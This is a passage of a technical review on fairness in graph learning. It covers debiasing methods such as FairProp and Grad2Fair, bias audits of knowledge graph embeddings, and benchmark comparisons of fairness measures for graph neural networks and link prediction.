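Accuracy falls by at most 0.4 points. The remaining gaps do not contradict the proof, because the table counts yes-or-no decisions, while the proof concerns average probabilities and allows for the spread within groups. When the system predicted numbers instead of labels, the gap was exactly zero on all three datasets. The error hardly changed on the two Pokec networks, but on a set of German credit records it rose by 19%, from 0.404 to 0.481.

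These losses are relative to APPNP, which was a weak baseline on the bail records in the Recidivism dataset. Another study, using a different GNN, reports accuracies of 83% to 87% on such records, with gaps of 4 to 6 points. Its setup differed, but a developer choosing between the two would hardly consider a drop to 66.8% negligible.

The shift can also move a person below someone who had a lower score, which the parity gap does not show. In the lending example, FairProp would subtract 1.2 from the averaged scores in group A and add 1.2 in group B. Half of each group would then get a loan, but a person in group A with a score of 51 would drop to 49.8 and be refused, while a person in group B with 49 would rise to 50.2 and be approved. Whether this corrects an injustice or creates one depends on why the groups' scores differed. Calculating the shift also requires knowing everyone's group.

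### Grad2Fair

Privacy law can prevent developers from knowing which demographic group each person belongs to. In *Grad2Fair*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the gap between groups without knowing or estimating anyone's group. They assumed that a model first learns shortcuts that work for the majority, then makes more mistakes on people for whom those shortcuts fail.

1. Train a GNN for a while, then continue only on the half of the people about whom it is most confident. This strengthens its reliance on shortcuts.
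2. Find the people in the training data whom this model classifies wrongly.
3. For each of them, calculate the gradient, which measures how much the model's error would change if the person's attributes changed slightly. Rescale the sizes of the gradients to run from 0 to 1.
4. Train a new model in which each misclassified person has the weight 1 + λ × (rescaled gradient) and everybody else has the weight 1.

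With λ = 10, misclassified people with rescaled gradients of 0, 0.5 and 1 would have weights of 1, 6 and 11. Training the new model therefore gives the most weight to the people for whom relying on shortcuts led to the largest errors.

The evidence that gradients reveal group membership is mixed. In seven artificial networks, the difference between two groups' average gradients correlated at 0.93 with the parity gap. Among misclassified people in the German credit records, the two groups' gradients hardly overlapped. On Pokec-z they overlapped completely, so the gradients contained little information about the groups.

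The table compares Grad2Fair with the same GNN trained normally. GCN and GIN are two common types of GNN.

| Dataset and GNN | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy, Grad2Fair | Parity gap, normal training | Parity gap, Grad2Fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, GCN | 73.8% | 75.0% | 11.9 points | 4.7 points |
| Credit, GIN | 74.6% | 74.8% | 11.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Pokec-n, GCN | 68.6% | 67.2% | 2.8 points | 0.9 points |
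| Pokec-z, GIN | 68.3% | 66.7% | 3.6 points | 1.6 points |

Accuracy fell by 1.4 to 1.6 points on the Pokec networks and rose slightly on Credit. On the bail records, Grad2Fair with GIN had a markedly lower F1 score. The results for Credit are also unstable. With GCN, the gap averaged 4.7 points over five runs, with a standard deviation of 4.6. There are several doubts about the Credit and bail datasets, including that researchers created the links by connecting people with similar records, so they are not social ties.

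Zhu and colleagues report results for Credit and Pokec-n without the stage that strengthens the shortcuts, after finding that omitting this stage improved both fairness and accuracy on data as biased as Credit. They could see this because they had group labels for the evaluation. For developers without such labels, they propose using the distance between the two main peaks in the distribution of gradients as a substitute. This distance tracked the amount of bias well in artificial networks, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90, but it could miss a real gap on a network like Pokec-z, where the groups' gradients overlap.

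## Bias in embeddings of knowledge graphs, 2019–2025

A knowledge graph is a database of facts stored as triples, each of which connects two entities by a relation, as in (Mona Lisa, was created by, Leonardo da Vinci). It has many kinds of links, whereas the links in a social network usually all mean the same thing, such as friendship. Wikidata, which volunteers edit, is a large public knowledge graph, as was Freebase until it closed in 2016. Search engines and voice assistants use such graphs to answer questions.

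Knowledge graphs have large gaps. Radstok, Chekol and Schäfer (2021) note in *Are knowledge graph embedding models biased* that Freebase lacks a nationality for more than three quarters of its people. Programs therefore use embeddings to predict missing facts, and a prediction about someone's profession may depend on their gender, ethnicity or religion.

### How TransE scores a fact

The best-known method, TransE, dates from 2013. It learns a vector for every entity and every relation. It scores a triple by adding the relation r to the first entity (the head, h) and measuring how close the result comes to the second entity (the tail, t):

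score(h, r, t) = −|h + r − t|

Suppose a woman's vector is (1, 2) and the vector for "has profession" is (2, −1). Their sum is (3, 1). If "banker" is at (3.2, 1.1) and "nurse" at (−1, 3), the distances from the sum are 0.22 and 4.47, so TransE rates "banker" as far more likely. Training uses negative sampling, as in word2vec, with false triples made by replacing an entity in a true triple with a random one.

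TransE trains embeddings so that adding the "has gender" vector to any woman's vector gives a result close to the vector for "female". Arduini, Noci and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Learning for Debiasing Knowledge Graph Embeddings* that this pushes people of the same gender close together. The later method TransH projects entities onto a different plane for each relation, so two women can be close together on the gender plane and far apart on the profession plane.

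### Making a person "more male"

Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues carried out the first audit of this kind in *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings* (2019). They argued that WEAT does not suit these embeddings because it compares vectors directly, while TransE adds a relation vector before comparing. In one example, a woman's vector is slightly closer to "nurse" than to "banker", but TransE predicts "banker".

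Comparing two people's scores did not work either. When the team compared Barack Obama with Michelle Obama, "military commander" came out among the 20 most female professions, although Wikidata had 1,077 male commanders and no female ones. Comparing Donald and Melania Trump gave very different lists. The audit therefore changes one person's vector at a time:

1. Train the embedding in the usual way.
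2. For one person, calculate the score for being male minus the score for being female.
3. Move the person's vector a small step in the direction that raises this difference fastest.
4. Calculate how much the person's score for each profession changes.
5. Repeat this for everyone in the graph, average the changes and rank the professions.

Fisher and colleagues used a version of TransE that scores a triple by the dot product (h + r) · t instead of the distance. With their step size of 0.01, the calculation then reduces to

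change in score = 0.01 × (male − female) · profession

If male − female is (2, 0), "banker" gains 0.064 and "nurse" loses 0.02. The person's vector drops out of the formula, so the result is the same for everybody and step 5 needs no averaging. The audit in effect measures where each profession lies on a line from "female" to "male", much as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with words. ComplEx multiplies vectors instead of adding them. The person's vector also drops out in ComplEx, but the vectors of the two relations affect the result.

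The table gives some of the findings. The result for nurses in Freebase comes from ComplEx and the others from TransE.

| Graph and direction of the shift | Profession | Gain in score | People in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata, female to male | banker | 0.121 | 6,664 men, 280 women |
| Wikidata, female to male | engineer | 0.103 | 27,333 men, 1,124 women |
| Wikidata, male to female | nurse | 0.108 | 1,896 women, 212 men |
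| Wikidata, African American to Jewish | economist | 0.104 | 27 Jewish, 15 African American |
| Wikidata, Jewish to African American | rapper | 0.094 | 900 African American, 1 Jewish |
| Wikidata, Catholic to Muslim | terrorist | 0.066 | 37 Muslims, 1 Catholic |
| Wikidata, British to American | professional wrestler | 0.132 | 1,790 Americans, 150 British |
| Freebase, male to female | nurse | 0.152 | 185 women, 20 men |
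| Freebase, Catholic to Muslim | warlord | 0.097 | 21 Muslims, no Catholics |

Some of the highest-scoring professions are gendered or religious by definition, such as "nun" and "Catholic priest". Scores from different comparisons are not on the same scale because they also depend on the distance between the two attribute vectors.

The scores mostly follow the number of people from each group in a profession, but not always. "Publisher" was scored as a Jewish profession, though Wikidata had 16 Jewish and 18 African American publishers. Fisher and colleagues present this as a bias that counting would miss, but comparing shares instead of raw counts would have found the same association. Publishers made up 1.0% of the 1,588 people labelled as Jewish in the graph and 0.1% of the 16,280 labelled as African American.

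Radstok and colleagues found that over 97% of the people in Wikidata have no recorded religion, so the results for religion are based on an unusual minority. Editors presumably record religion mostly when it seems relevant, as it does for priests and, to some editors, for terrorists.

### Does the embedding exaggerate?

Knowledge graph embeddings can encode people's gender even when the triples that state it are deleted before training. Arduini and colleagues found this in embeddings of DBpedia, a graph based on Wikipedia. A classifier predicted gender more accurately for people with more links, which suggests that many other facts contain clues to gender, perhaps including spouses and sports teams.

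Bourli and Pitoura (2020), in *Bias in Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, compared the bias in embeddings with the imbalance in the graph and concluded that the embeddings amplified the imbalance. Bourli's 2021 thesis of the same title extends this work. For each occupation, a program uses the embeddings to list the people most likely to have it. If 80% of the people with that occupation in the graph are women, one would expect eight women in the top ten. The table shows how far the lists departed from this expectation, in percentage points, for the five most male and five most female occupations in a large part of Wikidata.

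| | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men in male occupations, TransE | +2.0 | +4.0 | +4.4 | +3.6 |
| Women in female occupations, TransE | +16.0 | +7.0 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Men in male occupations, TransH | −6.0 | −2.0 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| Women in female occupations, TransH | +8.0 | +6.0 | +4.8 | +0.6 |

Five lists of ten contain only 50 people, so the largest figure, 16 points, corresponds to eight people. Radstok and colleagues, by contrast, found that women made up 13.4% of the politicians in a small sample of Wikidata but 20% of TransE's top 100. Women's share also rose slightly for writers, actors, footballers and physicists. Embeddings can therefore exaggerate an imbalance, but they do not always do so.

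### Searching for biased relations

An auditor who tests only gender and religion will not notice a bias connected with, say, first names. Keidar, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automatic Bias Detection in Knowledge Graphs*, therefore score a broad set of relations that describe people and leave it to the user to decide which scores matter. Two of their three measures use a classifier that predicts professions from people's vectors. Write ŷ for the predicted profession, y for the true one, and s = 1 for people with a given attribute, such as French nationality:

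demographic parity distance = sum over professions a of | P(ŷ = a | s = 1) − P(ŷ = a | s = 0) |

predictive parity distance = sum over professions a of | P(ŷ = a | y = a, s = 1) − P(ŷ = a | y = a, s = 0) |

The first measure adds up the statistical parity gaps for all professions. Keidar and colleagues say the second compares precision, but the formula they print adds up equal opportunity gaps. The third is the audit by Fisher and colleagues. The program averages each measure over all values of a relation, such as all nationalities.

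In a sample of Freebase, nationality had the highest demographic parity distance with all four embedding methods (0.28 to 0.36), and gender had the lowest of the three most common relations (0.13 to 0.19). The third measure ranked the relations differently from one method to another. In a larger sample of Wikidata, the position a person plays in a team had the highest demographic parity distance (1.11 to 1.26), which is unobjectionable because a position such as goalkeeper implies that the person is an athlete. First names had a distance of 0.51 to 0.63, and the researchers suggest that a user might want to remove their influence.

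Chance may account for part of these scores. The researchers dropped only groups with fewer than ten cases in the test data. In a group of ten people, one different prediction changes a profession's share by 10 points, and taking absolute values keeps such errors from cancelling out. Nationality has many small groups and gender has two large ones, so the ranking does not establish that nationality matters more than gender.

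Kraft and Usbeck (2022), in *The Lifecycle of "Facts"*, reviewed 18 papers on social bias in knowledge graphs. They criticised most of the measures for embeddings because researchers usually accept a measure if its results match familiar stereotypes, and seldom explain how to distinguish a weak bias from random variation. The one exception they name is Du, Zheng and colleagues (2022), who compared their measure with census data in *Understanding Gender Bias in Knowledge Base Embeddings* and found that it correlated with the share of women and men in each occupation.

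### How bias gets into the facts

Much of the bias is in the graph before anyone trains an embedding. According to Kraft and Usbeck, about 70% of the people in Wikidata are men and 20% are women, with no gender given for most of the rest. Women also face higher barriers to getting a biographical entry. Automatic imports add further distortions. Radstok and colleagues found that "researcher" was the most common occupation, at 20%, and attributed this to imports from scientific articles.

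Programs that extract facts from text can also work better for some groups than others. Kraft and Usbeck describe a study in which a program recognised marriages more reliably for men than for women, even though its data contained more married women.

Designers make further choices in the schema, which defines the kinds of entities and relations a graph may contain. They decide how many spouses a person can have, whether to record skin colour, and whether someone counts as a terrorist or a protester. In medicine, gaps in a schema led to under-reporting of race-related incidents.

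Das and Soni (2025), in *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata*, looked for differences between 21 countries and regions. They hid the occupations of half the people in each occupation, trained four kinds of embeddings and tested how well a classifier could recover the hidden occupations. With TransE, it recovered 90% of men's occupations and 86% of women's on average. With GeKC, a newer method, the figures were 90% and 81%. CompGCN, a graph neural network, showed no difference between men and women.

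The researchers then grouped the countries by how many occupations the classifier recognised better for men, better for women or equally well. The resulting division between the Global North and the Global South is less clear than they report. With two of the four methods, New Zealand and South Korea fell into the southern group, and with CompGCN, Brazil fell into the northern one. The groups may partly reflect how much Wikidata contains about each country, because the researchers counted occupations, and countries with more entries have more occupations to count. They also included occupations with as few as two women and two men, for which a single error can decide the result.

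### Adding women or removing gender

Radstok and colleagues blame the data rather than the embedding methods. They added real women from the full Wikidata to their small sample, which raised the number of women from 717 to 3,610. Among footballers, the data then had almost as many women as men, but 91 of TransE's top 100 were women. The team had chosen women with many links to the rest of the graph, which may have made them score unusually well. The predictions were skewed even though the data was nearly balanced, so the training method matters too.

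Du and colleagues estimated how much each triple contributes to the bias, as Brunet and colleagues had done for newspaper articles. According to Kraft and Usbeck, deleting the most influential triples worked better than deleting random ones, while adding artificial triples had inconsistent effects.

Other methods change the vectors. Bourli adapts hard debiasing to occupations by subtracting all or part of the gender component. Arduini and colleagues train an adversarial filter like Bose and Hamilton's, but add a penalty for changing the vectors more than necessary. The filter reduced the accuracy of gender prediction from about 67% to between 44% and 54%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The table shows the trade-offs of the two methods.

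| Method | Test of accuracy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full subtraction, TransE | Correct answer in the top ten | 76% | 71% |
| Full subtraction, TransH | Correct answer in the top ten | 79% | 77% |
| Filter, TransH | Occupation predicted correctly | 49% | 48–49% |
| Filter, TransD | Occupation predicted correctly | 49% | 41–44% |

The filter hurts the prediction of occupations with TransD but not with TransH, a related method, although Arduini and colleagues say that it does no harm. Sasaki (2025), in *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, also found clearer trade-offs between accuracy and fairness in knowledge graphs than in older test data.

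Fisher, Mittal and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing knowledge graph embeddings*, train the vectors to be neutral to sensitive attributes from the start, then add those attributes back for cases on an approved list. They report almost no loss of accuracy. Kraft and Usbeck note that some of the bias remained, probably because related facts still revealed the attribute.

### When a lopsided record is true

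Every president of the United States in Wikidata is a man. Fisher and colleagues observe that this historical record can't be corrected by adding fictional female presidents. Kraft and Usbeck agree that such a record is factual, but object to using it for predictions, because a program could infer that women cannot become president. They would rather base inferences on the world as it should be. Keidar and colleagues cite a warning from Krzysztof Janowicz's team that debiasing follows social norms and could turn into censorship.

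Much of this disagreement goes away if we separate storing facts from predicting them. Suppose a graph correctly records that 1 in 250 men and 1 in 1,200 women in it are bankers. A program checks new facts before adding them, and finds a newspaper report that is 500 times as likely to appear if the person is a banker than if they are not. The probability that the person is a banker is then 67% for a man and 29% for a woman. If the program accepts anything above 50%, it adds the fact for the man and rejects it for the woman on the same evidence. Both probabilities are correct, but the graph will omit the occupation of some women who are bankers, and the next embedding will be trained on a graph with a wider gender gap than the real one. The remedy in this case is to ignore gender when checking the report, which doesn't require changing any existing triples.

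The presidents are also an unusually simple case because the list is complete. For most professions, nobody knows how much of the gender gap reflects history and how much reflects editors' choices about whom to include. Adding a real woman they overlooked makes the graph more accurate and more balanced. To help fill these gaps, Kraft and Usbeck recommend recruiting a more varied group of editors, and point to Art+Feminism, a campaign to close the gender gap in Wikipedia and its sister projects.

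## What surveys and benchmarks of fair graph learning found, 2022–2026

By 2022 there were enough methods like Fairwalk and FairGNN for researchers to start surveying them. Charlotte Laclau, Christine Largeron and Manvi Choudhary surveyed methods from all of graph learning. April Chen, Ryan Rossi and colleagues covered only GNNs, and sorted them by input, technique and task. *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (2024) points out that the first survey has no numerical comparison and that the second is narrow. The surveys are therefore more useful for their definitions of fairness than for choosing a method. Benchmarks, which run many methods on the same data, began to appear in 2024.

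### Notions of fairness

The statistical parity gap and the equal opportunity gap measure group fairness by comparing averages over groups. Some researchers also measure the difference in accuracy between groups.

Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar predictions, whatever groups they belong to. If ŷ is a person's predicted probability of a favourable outcome and S(i, j) is the similarity of two people, one measure of unfairness is

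B = sum over pairs i, j of S(i, j) · |ŷ_i − ŷ_j|

Two loan applicants with a similarity of 0.9 and predictions of 0.8 and 0.3 add 0.45 to the sum. A program that gives everybody the same prediction scores a perfect zero, so B means little without the accuracy. In the 2024 benchmark, a method called InFoRM, which penalises this sum during training, reduced it from 12 million to 4,700 on bail records. The AUC fell only from 82.5 to 79.7 on those records, but it fell from 82.2 to 69.8 on a network of co-authors.

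Counterfactual fairness requires that the prediction about a person would have been the same if they had belonged to another group. NIFTY enforces a simple version, in which only the gender column changes. A full version would also need to account for the friends the person would then have had, which nobody can observe.

Degree-related fairness concerns members with few links. A GNN has less information about somebody with two friends than about somebody with two hundred, so its predictions may be worse for the first person. This becomes a disparity between groups if one group has fewer links than another.

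When a system predicts links, each prediction is about two people, so researchers assign the sensitive attribute to the pair. Dyadic fairness, which Peizhao Li and colleagues proposed in 2021, divides pairs into those from the same group and those from different groups:

dyadic parity gap = | mean prediction for same-group pairs − mean prediction for cross-group pairs |

The aim is to counteract homophily, since a system trained on a segregated network will mostly recommend links within groups. Until recently, most research on fair link prediction used this measure.

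### What dyadic parity hides

Suppose 20 men and 20 women join a professional network, and nobody has any contacts yet. The system recommends 78 of the 780 possible links.

| | Possible pairs | Recommended | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two men | 190 | 33 | 17.4% |
| Two women | 190 | 5 | 2.6% |
| All same-group pairs | 380 | 38 | 10% |
| A man and a woman | 400 | 40 | 10% |

A system can have a dyadic parity gap of zero and still recommend pairs of men almost seven times as often as pairs of women. In one such case, the average man appears in 5.3 recommendations and the average woman in 2.5. Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025) raised this objection to dyadic parity in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier*. They found that existing methods often had small dyadic gaps but recommended far too many pairs of one type.

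They also object that the measure ignores the order of recommendations, although users mostly look at the top of a list. As an alternative they use the normalised discounted KL divergence (NDKL), which came from research on search rankings:

NDKL = (1 / Z) · sum over k of D(p_k, π) / log₂(k + 1)

D(p, π) = sum over pair types i of p_i · log(p_i / π_i)

Here π contains the share of each pair type among the network's existing links, and p_k contains the shares among the first k recommendations. Z is the sum of the weights 1 / log₂(k + 1), which give the top places more influence. Suppose 50% of existing links are between two men (M), 30% between two women (W) and 20% between a man and a woman (X). The two lists below contain the same ten pairs in different orders.

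| Order of the recommendations | NDKL |
|---|---|
| M M M M M W W W X X | 0.51 |
| M W X M W M M X W M | 0.20 |

Even the second list can't reach zero, because one of the three types has to come first. In a list of 1,000, that unavoidable part shrinks to less than 0.01.

Mattos and colleagues' method, MORAL, would produce the second order. It trains a separate model for each pair type, then fills the list from the top. At each place, it chooses the type that brings the list closest to the network's own proportions and adds the best remaining pair of that type. In lists of 1,000 recommendations on six networks, MORAL had an NDKL of 0.01 to 0.04, compared with 0.06 to 0.11 for Fairwalk.

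Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, repeated the study and confirmed the criticism of dyadic parity. They also found errors in the published code, which among other things calculated the target proportions from people instead of pairs. Some of the competing methods did much better than first reported. The share of correct links in the lists of DetConstSort, an older reranking method, rose from between 0% and 55% in the original study to between 75% and 100% in the repetition, the same as MORAL's to two decimals. MORAL still had the lowest or joint lowest NDKL everywhere, but its lead over DetConstSort was at most 0.02.

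MORAL optimises almost the same quantity that NDKL measures, so Oldenburg and colleagues added a different measure, which makes a single comparison between the position-weighted shares of the whole list and the target. MORAL's lead was larger on this measure. They also tried more than two groups, such as ten age groups, which make 55 types of pair that each need their own model. As the number of types grew, the list departed further from the target, while the dyadic gap stayed near zero.

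A low NDKL only means that the recommendations match the existing network. In Mattos and colleagues' data, 5% of the links in the two Pokec networks are between groups, so a list with a perfect score would give 5% of its places to cross-group pairs. Oldenburg and colleagues therefore describe the aim as not amplifying bias, which is different from correcting it. Fairwalk, by contrast, is designed to make crossing between groups more common than it is in the network. A developer has to choose between these aims before using any of the measures to rank the methods.

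### Distance and position in the network

Dyadic parity also treats all cross-group links as equally valuable. Marey, Viard and Laclau (2026), in *k-hop Fairness*, describe a network with one mixed cluster and one single-group cluster. A system made to recommend more cross-group links will pick the most likely ones, which are in the mixed cluster, where people already know members of both groups. The dyadic gap shrinks, but the single-group cluster stays as isolated as before.

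Their measure looks at one distance at a time. For each person v, it takes everybody exactly k steps away, a set N_k(v), and calculates v's exposure to a group s:

exposure = (1 / |N_k(v)|) · sum over members u of s in N_k(v) of the predicted probability of a link between v and u

If a woman has ten people at distance three, and four of them are men with a predicted probability of 0.2 each, her exposure to men is 0.8 / 10 = 0.08. The program averages these exposures within each group. The unfairness at distance k is the largest difference between two groups in average exposure to the same group. Everyone counts equally in these averages, whereas the dyadic gap can depend heavily on a few well-connected members.

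In all the networks shown, the imbalance was largest among direct neighbours, but a network of political blogs also had a substantial imbalance at distance four. Predictions tended to be least fair at the distances where the network was most unbalanced. Correcting the imbalance at one distance can worsen it at another. Adding links to the blog network to reduce the imbalance at distance two also reduced it at distance one but increased it at distance three.

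They also adjusted finished predictions. This did not reduce accuracy at distance one, but only because people at that distance are already linked, so the adjustment changes no new recommendation. At distance two, where many new friendships form, it could reduce accuracy substantially. The distance-two result is more relevant to a service that suggests friends of friends.

Group imbalance in a network can take many forms besides homophily. Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, list a dozen, including differences in how many links people have and in how many shortest paths run through them. For any such property they calculate

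disparity = (average in one group − average in the other) / overall average

If men average 12 links and women 8, and the groups are equally large, the disparity is (12 − 8) / 10 = 0.4. The researchers generated 1,024 artificial networks for each of three settings (political opinion, friendship and scientific collaboration), varying the size of the minority and the strength of homophily. The fairness of predictions depended strongly on the network's structure, and methods designed to be fair remained sensitive to other imbalances even when homophily was held constant. A method's results on two or three networks are therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

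### A network that ignores the links

Most studies of fair GNNs had relied on the same few datasets. Qian and colleagues tested whether the links in these datasets were useful. They compared a GNN with a multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network that uses each person's attributes and ignores the links.

| Dataset | Accuracy, plain network | Accuracy, GNN | Parity gap, plain network | Parity gap, GNN | Equal opportunity gap, plain network | Equal opportunity gap, GNN |
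|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 71.4% | 71.5% | 7.3 | 36.7 | 3.3 | 28.8 |
| Bail | 88.1% | 84.5% | 0.8 | 7.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Credit default | 76.9% | 73.6% | 2.3 | 11.5 | 1.8 | 9.6 |
| Pokec-z | 65.2% | 69.4% | 2.8 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| Pokec-n | 67.4% | 70.2% | 6.6 | 7.8 | 8.7 | 11.6 |
| NBA players | 67.3% | 72.0% | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 3.3 |

In the first three datasets, the links did not meaningfully improve accuracy and usually made predictions much less fair. These datasets began as tables of clients or defendants, and their links only connect people with similar records, so the links give the GNN no information that the records don't already contain.

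The German data show how such links can do harm. Qian and colleagues' counts imply that 59% of the links join two people with the same credit outcome, compared with 58% of random pairs. But 80% of the links join two people of the same gender, compared with 57% of random pairs. Because the links are strongly related to gender and barely related to credit, a GNN that averages over them blurs the differences between individuals but keeps the difference between women and men.

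The case is less clear for the bail data. The plain network is more accurate and has a much smaller parity gap, but the equal opportunity gaps are nearly the same. The recorded outcomes of the two racial groups differ by 7.5 points, so a perfectly accurate model would have a parity gap of 7.5 points, about the same as the GNN's. The plain network is fairer only if the goal is parity. In the German data, the true difference is also 7.5 points. The plain network roughly matches it, while the GNN's gap is five times as large.

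Qian and colleagues state that the plain network beat FairGNN and NIFTY on every measure in these three datasets. Their table contradicts this for the German data, where FairGNN had a parity gap of 1.8 and NIFTY one of 4.8. FairGNN's small gap means little, though, because its results nearly match those of a program that approves everybody. Good credit risks make up 70% of the clients, so such a program would have an accuracy of 70% and no gap. FairGNN's accuracy was 69.8%, and its F1 score of 82.1 was also almost exactly what approving everybody would give. On the credit default data, giving everyone the same prediction would be right for 77.9% of people, more than any of the four programs achieved.

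The plain network also compares well with newer methods tested on such data. It was far more accurate than FairProp on the bail records, and on the credit default data it was slightly more accurate than Grad2Fair and had a smaller parity gap. These comparisons are rough because the set-ups differ, but a company with a table of clients would have little reason to turn it into a graph.

The links in the Pokec and NBA networks are real social ties, and using them improves accuracy by about 3 to 5 points. But the GNN's fairness gaps are mostly only slightly larger than the plain neural network's, so fairness methods have little to correct.

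### The rule for choosing the final model

A model's accuracy and fairness change from one pass through the training data to the next, so researchers need a rule for choosing which version to keep. Qian and colleagues found three such rules in use and applied them to the same methods.

| Version kept | NIFTY on German credit, accuracy | NIFTY on German credit, parity gap | FairGNN on NBA players, accuracy | FairGNN on NBA players, parity gap |
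|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fairest one above a minimum accuracy and AUC | 69.2% | 2.6 | 69.0% | 1.8 |
| The one with the lowest validation loss | 69.2% | 8.2 | 69.0% | 7.0 |
| The one with the highest validation AUC | 61.6% | 5.6 | 47.9% | 0.0 |

On the German data, NIFTY has a larger gap than the plain network's 7.3 under the second rule, but a smaller one under the other two. The zero in the last row is meaningless because that version of FairGNN had an F1 score of 0, meaning it never correctly predicted a high salary. The original NIFTY paper used the second rule for NIFTY and the third for FairGNN, so its comparison of the two methods partly reflects the difference in rules.

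Qian and colleagues propose using the same rule to choose a version of every method. Among versions that reach at least 90% to 95% of the best accuracy, AUC and F1 score, they choose the one with the smallest sum of the two fairness gaps. This rules out models that have small fairness gaps but predict poorly.

Even with a better rule, the results depend partly on chance. The paper's appendix compares the rules on the German data a second time, and their order changed. Choosing the lowest validation loss had given NIFTY its largest gap, but this time the gap was 1.1 points, smaller than under the other two rules in the table. The published accuracies imply a test set of 250 clients. With so few, the standard error of a parity gap is about 5 points, which is larger than many of the differences between methods.

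### New data with useful links

Qian and colleagues also built four datasets in which the links both help prediction and carry bias. Two are artificial and two come from Twitter. One Twitter dataset contains basketball and baseball players, with race as the sensitive attribute, and the other contains computer scientists and psychologists, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Each cell gives the accuracy and then the equal opportunity gap.

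| Dataset | Plain network | GNN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial 1 | 78.8% / 4.4 | 87.0% / 10.4 | 85.1% / 2.9 | 80.2% / 15.7 |
| Artificial 2 | 71.0% / 7.6 | 79.0% / 24.1 | 74.7% / 1.8 | 73.1% / 31.5 |
| Athletes | 66.9% / 9.0 | 95.2% / 3.5 | 94.5% / 2.2 | 89.0% / 4.1 |
| Occupations | 78.6% / 13.1 | 81.7% / 16.0 | 80.9% / 14.9 | 78.1% / 17.5 |

FairGNN is more accurate and fairer than a plain GNN on the artificial networks. On the two real networks, it lowers the GNN's gap by only about one point. NIFTY makes the gap larger on all four networks.

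The parity gap would be a poor measure of fairness for the athlete data. One sport accounts for 92% of the players in one racial group and 7% in the other, so a classifier that made no mistakes would have a parity gap of about 85 points, compared with the GNN's 81.

The team also repaired the German, bail and credit data by adding and removing links. On the repaired German data, the GNN's accuracy rises to 82.1%. But the researchers used people's true credit outcomes to choose which kinds of links to add, so the links now contain some information about the outcome the GNN is predicting. The repaired datasets can test whether a method resists biased links, but they are not evidence that links between similar clients are useful to a bank.

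### Ten methods on seven datasets

*A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* covers seven methods for group fairness and three for individual fairness, more than Qian and colleagues covered. Its seven datasets include the same German, bail and credit default data. It has no plain network for comparison, and it chooses settings by the lowest validation loss, which does not account for fairness.

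Fairwalk and CrossWalk did best on the parity and equal opportunity gaps, and the benchmark paper recommends them to users who care most about these. On the German data, however, their AUCs were 54 and 51, close to the 50 that guessing gives, and predictions that are almost random will hardly differ between groups. The evidence from real networks is better. On Pokec-z, Fairwalk had a parity gap of 0.6 points, compared with 5.5 for DeepWalk, and lost less than 2 points of accuracy. On the larger of two new co-author networks, Fairwalk was fairer and more accurate than DeepWalk.

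The benchmark's average rankings leave out datasets on which methods ran out of memory. If only the datasets on which every method ran were kept, the rankings rest on the German, bail and credit default data alone, because EDITS and FairEdit, two methods that change the links or attributes, failed on the other four datasets, which are the real networks. No method was among the best on all three measures of group fairness. The methods based on random walks did well on the two gaps, but some GNNs had smaller differences in accuracy between groups.

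### Predicting professions in knowledge graphs

To get larger real datasets, Sasaki took networks of people from the knowledge graphs YAGO, DBpedia and Wikidata. The task was to predict a person's field of work. The sensitive attribute was gender in Wikidata and Western or non-Western nationality in YAGO and DBpedia. The study combined eight methods with four types of GNN and three rules for stopping training. The table shows four of the methods with one common GNN. FairSIN tries to neutralise the sensitive information during training, and FairDrop removes links that cause biased predictions. The last two rows are calculated from the number of people in each group and occupation.

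| | YAGO, accuracy | YAGO, parity gap | DBpedia, accuracy | DBpedia, parity gap | Wikidata, accuracy | Wikidata, parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GNN | 69.9% | 24.4 | 54.9% | 10.0 | 67.1% | 2.0 |
| FairGNN | 66.5% | 18.8 | 56.7% | 13.9 | 66.5% | 0.2 |
| FairSIN | 71.1% | 22.1 | 60.0% | 18.0 | 73.0% | 21.1 |
| FairDrop | 61.6% | 12.5 | 56.0% | 7.1 | 66.7% | 2.0 |
| Always predicting the commoner field | 51.9% | 0 | 61.1% | 0 | 66.8% | 0 |
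| A program without mistakes | 100% | 2.1 | 100% | 12.5 | 100% | 55.7 |

Sasaki found a clearer trade-off between accuracy and fairness in knowledge graphs. Sasaki also found that methods meant to improve fairness often raise accuracy but widen fairness gaps, as FairSIN did on Wikidata.

The last two rows suggest a simpler explanation for Wikidata. In this sample, 77% of the men but only 21% of the women are politicians. The ordinary GNN and FairGNN do no better than calling everybody a politician, so they have almost no parity gap. Any program that learns to recognise politicians will have a larger one, because its predictions will move towards the 56-point gap already in the records. The equal opportunity gap would be the better measure, but FairSIN does worse there too, with 13.7 points compared with 0.8 for the ordinary GNN, so the base rates do not fully explain its results.

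The YAGO results are stronger evidence than those from DBpedia. The two groups in YAGO hardly differ in their true occupations, yet the ordinary GNN had a parity gap of 24 points and an equal opportunity gap of 33. FairDrop halved both gaps but lowered accuracy by 8 points. On DBpedia, none of the methods in this setting did better than always predicting the more common field, so their gaps are not very informative.

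On the knowledge graphs, the rule for when to stop training accounted for 47% of the variation in the parity gap and 50% of the variation in the equal opportunity gap. The choice of method accounted for 48% of each, and the type of GNN for only 2% to 4%. A developer could therefore change a system's measured fairness about as much by stopping training at a different point as by switching methods.

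### FairGNN and NIFTY in all three benchmarks

All three benchmarks include FairGNN, NIFTY and the Pokec networks, so readers can check whether the improvements recur. The table shows parity gaps in points. Sasaki used two samples of each network.

| Benchmark and network | Ordinary GNN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|
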